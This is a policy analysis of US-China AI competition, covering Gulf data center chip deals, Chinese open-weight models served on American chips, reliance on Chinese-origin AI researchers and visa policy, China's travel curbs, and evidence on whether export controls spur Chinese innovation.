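In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE partnership included a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi and American approval to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first project on the campus is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

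The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate that a server with 72 of Nvidia's B300-generation chips uses about 140 kilowatts. If all the power went to such servers, with none for cooling, the number of chips would be:

chips = power in kilowatts / 140 × 72

| Part of the campus | Power | Chips it could run |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 103,000 |
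| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 514,000 |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 2.6 million |

The first phase would have about four-fifths as much compute as the average top Chinese developer. The whole campus would have more than the roughly 2 million B300-equivalents that all Chinese companies now own and rent.

China couldn't have supplied the UAE on this scale. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at about 350,000 B300-equivalents, fewer than the 500,000 chips the UAE may import in one year. The deal has therefore taken few sales from Huawei so far. Its value against China depends on whether it stops the UAE from buying Chinese chips in the 2030s, which nobody can know yet.

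The risk of leakage is easier to estimate. If a tenth of the 500,000 chips imported in one year served Chinese developers, the developers' compute would grow by 2.5%, and by the formula that relates compute to delay, they would gain less than a week. If all the chips did, the developers would gain one to two months. An occasional breach would therefore matter little, but a general failure of the security terms would cancel much of what the United States gains by restricting rented chips.

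A month after the announcement, American officials had still not decided what security conditions to set or how to enforce them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The Commerce Department has since authorized large purchases by G42 and by Humain, a Saudi company, subject to security and reporting conditions.

A similar deal with Qatar followed on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the deal will allow up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. The deal requires customer checks and controls on physical and remote access, and BIS will monitor compliance. Two-thirds of the chips are for data centers that American companies operate. Having American operators may be the best safeguard, since Washington can penalize an American company much more easily than one owned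 by a foreign state.

War is a bigger threat to the UAE project than smuggling. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The schedule in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) predates the fighting with Iran.

In Carnegie's model, a data center in the UAE is normally worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. With a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, it is worth 1.7% less. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and insurance at 1%, it is worth 7.8% less, and the UAE falls to sixth place. Even that may be optimistic, because one estimate after the fighting began put war insurance at 5% of the amount covered. An operator that paid that rate every year on all its equipment would do much worse than in either scenario.

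### American chips that run Chinese models

Exporting chips doesn't ensure that customers use American models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) points out that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers run Chinese models on its chips. Because these models are open-weight, a cloud company can download one and sell access to it without renting anything to a Chinese customer. The November rule covers computing power supplied to companies based in China, so it doesn't appear to apply to this business.

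Hosting Chinese models in American data centers weakens one of the main effects of the chip shortage. Chinese developers have too few chips to serve users around the world, but American data centers can do it for them. When Amazon serves DeepSeek's models to foreign users, DeepSeek can keep more of its own scarce chips for training and experiments.

How much money this brings to China is less clear. Bresnick and colleagues say Chinese developers earn revenue directly when others deploy their models. But a cloud company can often run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so revenue probably grows much more slowly than use. The larger benefit may be influence, as programmers get used to Chinese models and build products around them.

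Washington could forbid American cloud companies to host Chinese models, but customers could still download them and run them on their own chips. CSIS notes that Chinese models perform well and cost less per token than American ones, so customers have good reasons to want them. The exports program may not change this, because although each package must include models, buyers can choose individual layers, and a buyer that takes only the chips can run DeepSeek on them. Better and cheaper American open-weight models would address the problem more directly than selling more chips.

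### Why partners want other suppliers

Many governments want American technology without depending on Washington for it. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) argues that the United States offers partners "AI sovereignty on its terms" while many of those partners are trying to depend on it less. The UAE has to balance its alliance with the United States against trade with China, its largest trading partner, and is also pursuing a joint data center venture with France worth more than $30 billion.

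American policy has given partners more reason to worry. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to AI models under a US national security order. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) treats Washington's "off switch" as an investment risk for Canadian provinces betting on data centers. According to an article listed on Just Security's *export controls* page, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from predictable, rules-based export controls. Even a successful deal can depend heavily on Washington. A large data center opened in Armenia in August, and *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) attributes its existence to an American license.

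A country that turns away from an American supplier doesn't necessarily turn to China. France moved its national health data from Microsoft's cloud to a French company's after years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, and China gained nothing from the move. A new European or Indian cloud company would also probably buy Nvidia chips, because Huawei has no chips to spare. Moving away from American suppliers will help China more once Huawei can export in volume, and how soon that happens depends largely on the export controls on chipmaking tools and memory.

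## Dependence on Chinese AI researchers

The United States has much less control over the supply of AI researchers than over the supply of chips. About half of the world's leading AI researchers began their careers in China, and they make up over a third of those working at American institutions. If the United States refuses to admit a researcher from China, that person will probably end up working there, whereas chips it refuses to sell to China can go to American buyers instead.

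### Where the researchers come from

The best-known data cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences. It treats the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as the country of origin, which is only a rough guide to nationality. The Economist later applied the same method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, in an article reprinted as *China is winning the AI talent race*. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* add information on where the researchers worked.

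| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | No figure |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | No figure |
| Chinese origin, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

Chinese-origin authors working in the United States made up 16% of all authors in both 2019 and 2022 (the second row multiplied by the fourth). Other authors at US institutions fell from 43% of the total to 26%, though the conference nearly doubled in size, so a falling share doesn't mean fewer people. America therefore became more dependent on Chinese researchers, even as the proportion of Chinese-origin authors who worked there fell from 56% to about 34%.

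NeurIPS authors include only people who publish, and leading American developers publish less than they used to, so their staffs may not have the same mix. China also has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*.

### Who stays and who goes home

Two studies of where Chinese AI researchers go on to work seem to contradict each other. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin authors from NeurIPS 2019 who were then at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to work in China and three were in other countries, a loss of about 2.3% a year. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

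The second study, by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution, examines the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. The first version, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), covered 223 authors. The June 2026 update covers 356, of whom 271 have known affiliations. Just over half of these have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China.

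The studies differ because they sample different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 100 of them go home. A study that follows all 1,000 will find that 90% stayed, while a study of a Chinese company that hired some of the 100 will find that nearly all its American-trained staff returned. The Carnegie figure is therefore the better guide to how many researchers stay in the United States, and the Hoover figures show where a leading Chinese developer finds its staff. Johnston and Zegart also report that how long researchers had been in the United States did not predict whether they remained, but only 13 people in their data had stayed five years or more, which is too few to settle the question.

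DeepSeek's staff is more international than its reputation suggests. In the Hoover data, 80 DeepSeek authors have had some American affiliation, and as a group they are the most cited. A core team of 31 people appears on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, and only ten of them are known to have worked solely in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, by contrast, describes the company's breakthrough model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China".

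Even if few researchers return to China, those who do can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of Carnegie's ten returnees, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot made the best Chinese model of summer 2026.

### What the 89% figure counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to America has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year alone. But the chart behind this claim shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures and can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if monthly arrivals fell from 500 to 200 and departures fell from 264 to 174, arrivals would be down 60%, but net flow would be down 89%, from 236 to 26.

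The net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. These seem to be monthly averages, which would mean the country gained about 312 people in 2025, compared with 3,900 in the peak year. The United States has 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data, so even the peak inflow added less than 2% a year to the total.

The 89% figure is also very weak evidence about Chinese researchers, because the data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent only outside China. Stanford HAI notes elsewhere in the report that the American and Indian flows nearly mirror each other. Much of the decline therefore probably reflects fewer Indians moving to America, or more of them going home.

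Newer figures show a similar but less dramatic trend. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), published in June, found that international moves by people with doctorates in any field had fallen 19%, and that English-speaking countries had lost ground to continental Europe. The most recent evidence on Chinese AI researchers, the 2025 NeurIPS sample, suggests that their share of America's top researchers has stopped rising.

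### Visas, investigations and pay

American visa policy toward Chinese students has shifted so much that a student considering a five-year doctorate in the United States has to guess which policy will last. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support the military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as were then enrolled.

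In September 2025 Trump also put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work permit for skilled foreigners, initially for 12 months. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* puts the previous cost at $2,000 to $5,000. The government soon exempted people already in the country who were switching from another visa, so a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could usually avoid the fee, while an engineer hired directly from Hangzhou could not. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gave the highest-paid applicants four entries in the H-1B lottery and the lowest-paid only one. Large AI companies can afford the fee and pay well enough to benefit from the lottery rule, but both changes will be harder on startups.

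Suspicion of Chinese researchers has been another deterrent. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a program to prosecute economic espionage linked to China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of its prominent cases against Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them. Some engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew.

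The American and Chinese research communities are also separating. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the US government has restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI. In late March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions, which caused an uproar among researchers. If NeurIPS kept such a ban, it would become a worse source of data on Chinese talent.

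Still, although other studies found a sharp rise in departures across many scientific fields, most Chinese AI researchers in America have stayed. Pay is probably a large part of why they stay. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American developers can offer higher salaries because they have more revenue, and that Chinese researchers also come for the compute and the colleagues. He says China's economy is weak and the founders of AI companies there cannot forget Beijing's crackdown on the technology billionaire Jack Ma.

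China also attracts researchers. Its government has recruited scientists from abroad for decades with grants and prestigious posts, and the ten returnees in Carnegie's sample did well. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Several Chinese companies now offer frontier work, which ambitious researchers had few chances to do in China a decade ago.

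### China's travel limits

Beijing has begun to treat its AI researchers as a strategic asset that it could lose:

- March 2025: officials reportedly advise AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.
- May 2026: Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad.
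- September 15, 2026: new national rules take effect. They allow exit bans on people who break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
- September 28, 2026: Bloomberg reports that some executives' spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which summarizes the story, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it may not apply to every restricted person's family.

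China has long held the passports of academics and managers of state companies. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that the focus on AI and the extension to private firms are new. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) reports that officials grew more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later made Meta undo.

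These limits help China keep its senior staff by making it much harder for an American company to hire an established engineer from DeepSeek. But they also risk driving students away and discouraging researchers abroad from returning. InternetUA relays Bloomberg's warning that people with global ambitions may now have to choose early in their careers whether to leave. A researcher in California who is thinking of going home to China also has to consider that leaving again could be hard.

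### Keeping Chinese researchers out

Supporters of exclusion worry that a single insider could copy a frontier model's parameters or pass on what a company learned from its failed experiments. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that the danger is real. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

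Researchers also take much knowledge out of the US legally. DeepSeek's American-trained researchers could use what they had learned without stealing files. Refusing them visas would have kept them from training in the US, but they might have learned much of the same elsewhere, since over half of their colleagues never left China.

Nobody has a good public estimate of how much AI technology spies have taken. The collapsed prosecutions suggest that the government has accused too many people, but undetected thefts would never appear in court records. Even if the estimate were high, nationality would be a poor test, because almost everyone it excluded would be innocent and it would not stop hackers or employees of other nationalities whom China recruits. A company can reduce the same risk by limiting how many staff can copy a model's parameters and by recording who opens sensitive files. Those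 measures slow everyone's work a little, but they don't require the company to give up a third of its researchers.

Chinese-origin researchers in the United States were 16% of all authors in the 2022 NeurIPS figures, which gives a rough estimate of the loss from full exclusion.

| Case | Authors in the US | Authors in China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual figures for 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| All Chinese-origin researchers leave the US, and half go to China | 26% | 36% |
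| All leave, and all go to China | 26% | 44% |

In either case the United States would lose its lead in top researchers. No serious proposal would expel everyone at once, and some of these researchers are now American citizens. A ban on new students would have the same effect more slowly, as older researchers retired and nobody replaced them. The Hoover Institution also warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could lead China to develop its own talent faster while reducing American influence.

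Excluding Chinese researchers makes more sense in narrow cases, such as an applicant whose studies the Chinese military funds, or a job with direct access to a frontier model's parameters. It is a poor general policy because its harms are large and fairly certain, while its benefits come from reducing leaks that less harmful measures could also reduce.

### Recruiting more of them

When a researcher moves from a Chinese developer to an American one, China loses talent that the United States gains. Sheehan, quoted in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), calls the American AI industry "the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent". Most researchers who come to the United States stay, so each visa brings a large benefit.

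Recruiting Chinese researchers would strengthen the United States more reliably than it would weaken China. China produces about 77,000 new science and engineering doctorates a year, so losing a few hundred of them would hardly hurt it, though losing a few hundred key researchers might. DeepSeek's core team has 31 members, for example, and the company could lose months of work if five of them left. But Beijing now stops such researchers from traveling, so American companies can't count on reaching them.

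The United States could most realistically recruit students and people in their first jobs, before Beijing considers them important. It could attract more of them with faster, more predictable visas and a secure route from a doctorate to permanent residence. This would cost taxpayers little compared with the cost of data centers. Some of these students would eventually return to China, and one might found a company like Moonshot. But at the rates in Carnegie's sample, the United States would keep almost nine for each one who went to China.

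American security officials would still have to check applicants, and more recruits would give Chinese intelligence more chances to place an agent or pressure a recruit. Beijing can also threaten recruits' relatives who remain in China, and its new family travel rules increase that leverage. Recruiting more people therefore requires better security inside AI companies, which would be worth having anyway.

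### Can talent make up for scarce chips?

Skilled researchers are one likely reason why Chinese models lag by less than the shortage of chips alone would predict.

But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a Chinese developer has as many researchers as an American one but a tenth of the compute, each of its researchers can run only about a tenth as many experiments of the same size. Hiring more researchers would leave each with even less compute. Talent can therefore help China stay close behind, but it is less likely to put China ahead.

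There is less evidence that scarce compute drives researchers out of China. Wang's account is plausible, and Beijing would have little reason to restrict travel if it thought nobody wanted to leave. But a large exodus caused by the shortage should have raised the Chinese share of top researchers at US institutions after the chip controls began in October 2022, and the share instead fell from 38% that year to about 35% in 2025. American visa policy and better jobs in China may have hidden the effect, and the compute gap has widened since then.

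The chip controls and visa restrictions work against each other. The controls make compute scarce in China, which gives researchers a reason to move to America, but visa restrictions stop them from coming. An administration that kept the controls and admitted more Chinese students would benefit more from both policies.

This dependence on Chinese researchers may not last. If AI systems take over much of AI research, as Parrack expects, a country's research capacity will depend more on its chips and less on its people. For now, America's lead depends partly on Chinese researchers who could choose to work for China instead.

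## Whether restrictions speed up Chinese innovation

Many critics accept that the restrictions hurt China now but expect them to make it a stronger rival later. They make three claims: a chip shortage forces Chinese developers to invent better algorithms, export controls give Chinese chipmakers a market they couldn't have won from Nvidia, and China is winning in parts of AI where the best chips matter less. The claim about chipmakers has the most evidence.

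### What scarcity does for algorithms

Chinese developers get much of the credit for several ways of doing the same work with less computing. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. MiniMax's M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion, or 2.4%, for each token. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so M4 does about 130 billion operations per token, compared with about 5.5 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters.

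Another target is attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. The model also stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which takes up high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Sparse attention uses only the earlier passages that seem most relevant, while compressed attention shrinks this cache. According to Chan (2026), DeepSeek developed its own form of sparse attention, which Z.ai and other Chinese developers adopted.

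Developers also save memory and computing by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run in 4 bits.

The chip controls influenced some of this work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which had slower chip-to-chip connections than the chips Americans used. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an analyst who observed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for such chips. MiniMax says limited HBM was a primary constraint on its research. Its M4 model therefore keeps most of its cache on solid-state drives, which are much slower, and fetches each piece while the chip is still working on the previous layer.

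According to Chi and Xu, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, but they don't report how he measured it. MiniMax itself reports smaller gains over its previous design, with a cache a quarter of the size, prompts read 4.48 times as fast and answers written eight times as fast. A developer can also make a big gain over its own earlier system by fixing whatever made it slow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured progress depends heavily on the starting point, and that improvements can yield less together than their separate gains suggest. The 55-fold figure therefore doesn't mean that M4 needs a fifty-fifth of the computing power of an American model.

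MiniMax also reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT produces three times as much text as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, though the Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's computing power. But this compares two models as well as two chips, and M4 would presumably run faster on the GB300.

### Whether American developers use the same methods

More efficient methods help China narrow the gap only while American developers lack them, and American developers already have the same methods or can copy them. Google researchers were using mixtures of experts in language models by 2017, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model. Chan writes that American developers and chipmakers are working together on 4-bit arithmetic. CSIS found that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods without publishing them, and were adapting others within weeks of R1's release.

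American developers then use the savings to train better models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". Anthropic also seems to economize on compute. A review of MiniMax M4 on the Chinese site Huxiu cites Anthropic as saying that it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 100 trillion trillion operations, and that people overestimate how much compute a frontier model needs.

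Under the lag formula, an efficiency advantage shortens China's lag only until American developers adopt the same method. Suppose Chinese developers triple their efficiency with a method nobody else has. A compute ratio of ten then has the effect of a ratio of 3.3, and the lag falls from 11 months to between five and six. It returns to 11 months once American developers adopt the method. To cancel a tenfold shortage permanently, Chinese developers would need to stay ten times as efficient as their rivals. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would have to stay about two years ahead in research while publishing much of it. The rate is uncertain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated it at four to eight times a year from two families of Meta's models. Even at eight times a year, China would need a lead of more than a year.

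A shortage of compute may also make the best methods harder to find. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several well-known improvements on a small model. Some helped at any size, but those that depend on a lot of compute had no effect or made the model slightly worse, and most of the valuable advances the paper surveyed were of this kind. A developer with only enough compute for small experiments might discard these methods. But the test model was far smaller than anything DeepSeek trains, so this is a bigger problem for universities and startups than for China's leading developers.

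Economizing on chips also takes engineers' time. MiniMax rebuilt about 80% of its technical infrastructure in a year, according to iFeng's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026). The resulting model, M4, is impressive, but Huxiu's review puts it only 12th on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro and behind 11 closed models. Scarcity has probably made Chinese developers better at using few chips, but there is little sign that it has made them better overall than they would have been with more chips.

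### The market for Chinese chips

Nvidia had about 95% of China's market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was quoted in an Associated Press story reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) summarizes the research firm IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 and includes growth rates, from which the previous year's figures can be estimated.

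| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | About 310,000 | 572,000 |
| All chips other than graphics processors, including Huawei's | About 560,000 | 1.02 million |

Four Chinese designers (Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin) made 95% of the chips in the last row. Together they outsold Nvidia, which was still the largest single supplier. Nvidia's 678,000 chips are hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that the company's share of China's AI data center market had fallen to effectively nothing. IDC may count weaker chips that Huang leaves out. Unit counts also overstate the Chinese companies' position, because their chips are generally less powerful.

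Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Chan. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Cambricon and Huawei are set to dominate the market for AI servers.

Beijing now protects this market as actively as Washington does. It has kept out most of the H200s that the United States approved. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that it has also told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Foreign companies sold $38 billion of these tools in China in 2024, about three-quarters of the market, so raising the Chinese share from a quarter to a half would bring Chinese toolmakers almost $13 billion more a year.

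The state invests directly too. Its main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The round after the 2022 controls was about as large as the first two combined.

### Was self-sufficiency already the plan?

Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial program from 2015, called for China to make 70% of its core components and materials at home within ten years. Chinese science was also becoming more independent. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced the research behind Chinese patents and found that China's share of that research passed America's in 2021.

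These plans show what the government wanted, but Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia. An internet company had little reason to accept worse chips and unfamiliar software while it could still buy the best. The controls gave private companies the same interest in Chinese chips that the government already had. Chan argues that two rounds of US action, against Huawei under the first Trump administration and against the whole industry in 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated China's efforts. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches a similar conclusion.

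The controls probably sped up China's chip industry, but that is a weak argument for lifting them now. Bresnick points out that Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies again at any time, so it would continue its subsidies even if the controls were paused. Beijing's response to the H200 offer supports him. Most of the harm from provoking China has already happened, and withholding chips still helps the US for as long as China is short of them.

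New restrictions can still create protected markets. The MATCH Act, for example, would give Chinese makers of lithography machines customers who now prefer ASML. The Chinese companies already have government support and a 50% quota, so the bill might have less effect than the 2022 controls did, but it would still have some.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are now commonly used to run finished models. Training models on them is harder, especially pre-training, the first stage, which uses raw data. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. According to Chi and Xu, several less prominent models have been.

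| Model | Developer | What Chinese chips did |
|---|---|---|
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Everything from pre-training on, with 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910Cs |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | All training, with a cluster of 50,000 chips |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training |
| M4 | MiniMax | Running the model, on Huawei and T-Head chips |

This is clear progress from when DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for R2 on Ascend chips. But Xing4.1's chips are equivalent to only about 6,000 H100s, around half a percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China Telecom and Huawei also had to adjust the model's design to suit the chips. Chi and Xu, who write for a state-run newspaper with a strong incentive to celebrate these projects, give no benchmark results for them. MiniMax says it used several kinds of chips during M4's development but doesn't say which ones it used for pre-training.

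The software around Chinese chips may matter more than any of these models. On December 1, DeepSeek published the system it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. In live use, one Ascend card brought in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. If the card cost $20,000 and was always busy, it would earn back its purchase price in about seven weeks, before electricity, servers and staff. FlagOS, a free software system from a Beijing research institute, lets developers adapt a new model to 12 chips within a day. These tools make it easier for developers to leave Nvidia's CUDA, and the tools will still exist if the controls end.

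### What economists have measured

Several economic studies ask whether export controls made Chinese companies innovate more. Most use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (unrestricted after − unrestricted before)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as the general rise in Chinese patents.

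The best evidence that controls spur innovation is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In 2007, the United States restricted sales to China of 59 categories of civilian goods with military uses. BIS had proposed controlling 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compared companies that had imported goods in the controlled categories with companies that had imported only those in the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and companies replaced only part of them from other countries. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers applied for 4.6 times as many patents related to the controlled goods as before.

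The comparison isn't perfect, because BIS dropped products partly for having less military value. If Beijing was already giving more support to militarily useful technology, some of the increase would have happened anyway. The controlled goods were also much easier to replace than EUV machines.

Other studies look at the Entity List, an American list of organizations that can receive certain goods only under license. Their results conflict.

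| Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Added to the list from 2013 to 2019 | 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Traded on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017 to 2022 | More patents and more research spending |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and IT, 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending |
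| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched each company on the US Entity List with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Innovation fell at the listed companies, and the whole decline came from those that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing those partners caused it. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found instead that listing increased innovation, mainly in companies with more competition and higher costs.

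Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, explain why some earlier studies may have found a boost to research where there was none. Those studies measured research spending as a share of a company's assets. If a company keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its assets shrink from 100 million to 64 million, that share rises from 10% to almost 16%.

Huawei's research budget grew more slowly after the US put the company on the Entity List in 2019. It rose about 7% a year, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022, compared with 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. People often cite the increase as defiance, but such figures mislead when they leave out the earlier growth rate.

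The evidence on productivity is just as mixed. Hayakawa and Yang found that listed companies' output per worker gradually rose. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that revenue fell much more than employment, which implies that revenue per worker fell by more than a third. It also found no significant effect on solvency, so the list shrinks companies but doesn't usually put them out of business. Hayakawa and Yang found that more severely restricted companies received more government subsidies, which may help explain their survival.

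The studies agree most about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to restricted ones, and Liu and colleagues found a similar rise among suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found more innovation among the Chinese suppliers of listed companies, led by state-owned firms. When a listing was announced, Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48% while American suppliers' shares lost 2.93%. This suggests that, in the AI industry, controls help Chinese toolmakers and chip designers more than the developers who have to buy from them.

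None of these studies measures progress in AI, and most of their data come from before the October 2022 chip controls. Patents are also a poor measure of the skills China lacks, since a company can double its patents without learning to make a working EUV machine. Chinese companies may also file fewer patents abroad just because they expect to sell less there, which is how *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) explains a fall in foreign applications after American restrictions. The studies make it hard to believe that controls have no effect on innovation, but they can't show whether suppliers gain more than everyone else loses.

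### Open models, low prices and robots

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on measures other than having the most capable model. Chan, who works at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about artificial general intelligence than about using AI throughout the economy.

China's best results are in open-weight models. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and developers have built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese and American scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Almost no American patents mention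 these models, though companies may prefer not to disclose that they use them.

The controls may have encouraged this openness, since nobody can cut off a company's access to a model it has already downloaded. Jin and colleagues counted forks, which are copies that programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major American policy announcements, each Chinese language-model project gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for each American project. Chinese research also shifted toward compressing models and running them efficiently after October 2022. But ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls began, and OpenAI has never offered it in China, so Chinese programmers would have wanted models they could run themselves even without the restrictions.

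Chan notes that American companies still earn far more from their models, which most of them keep closed. Low prices per token can also mislead, because a model that needs many more tokens saves less money than its price suggests. M4 costs less per token than many smaller Chinese models, but Huxiu's reviewer found that it thinks for so long that building a web page usually takes at least ten minutes.

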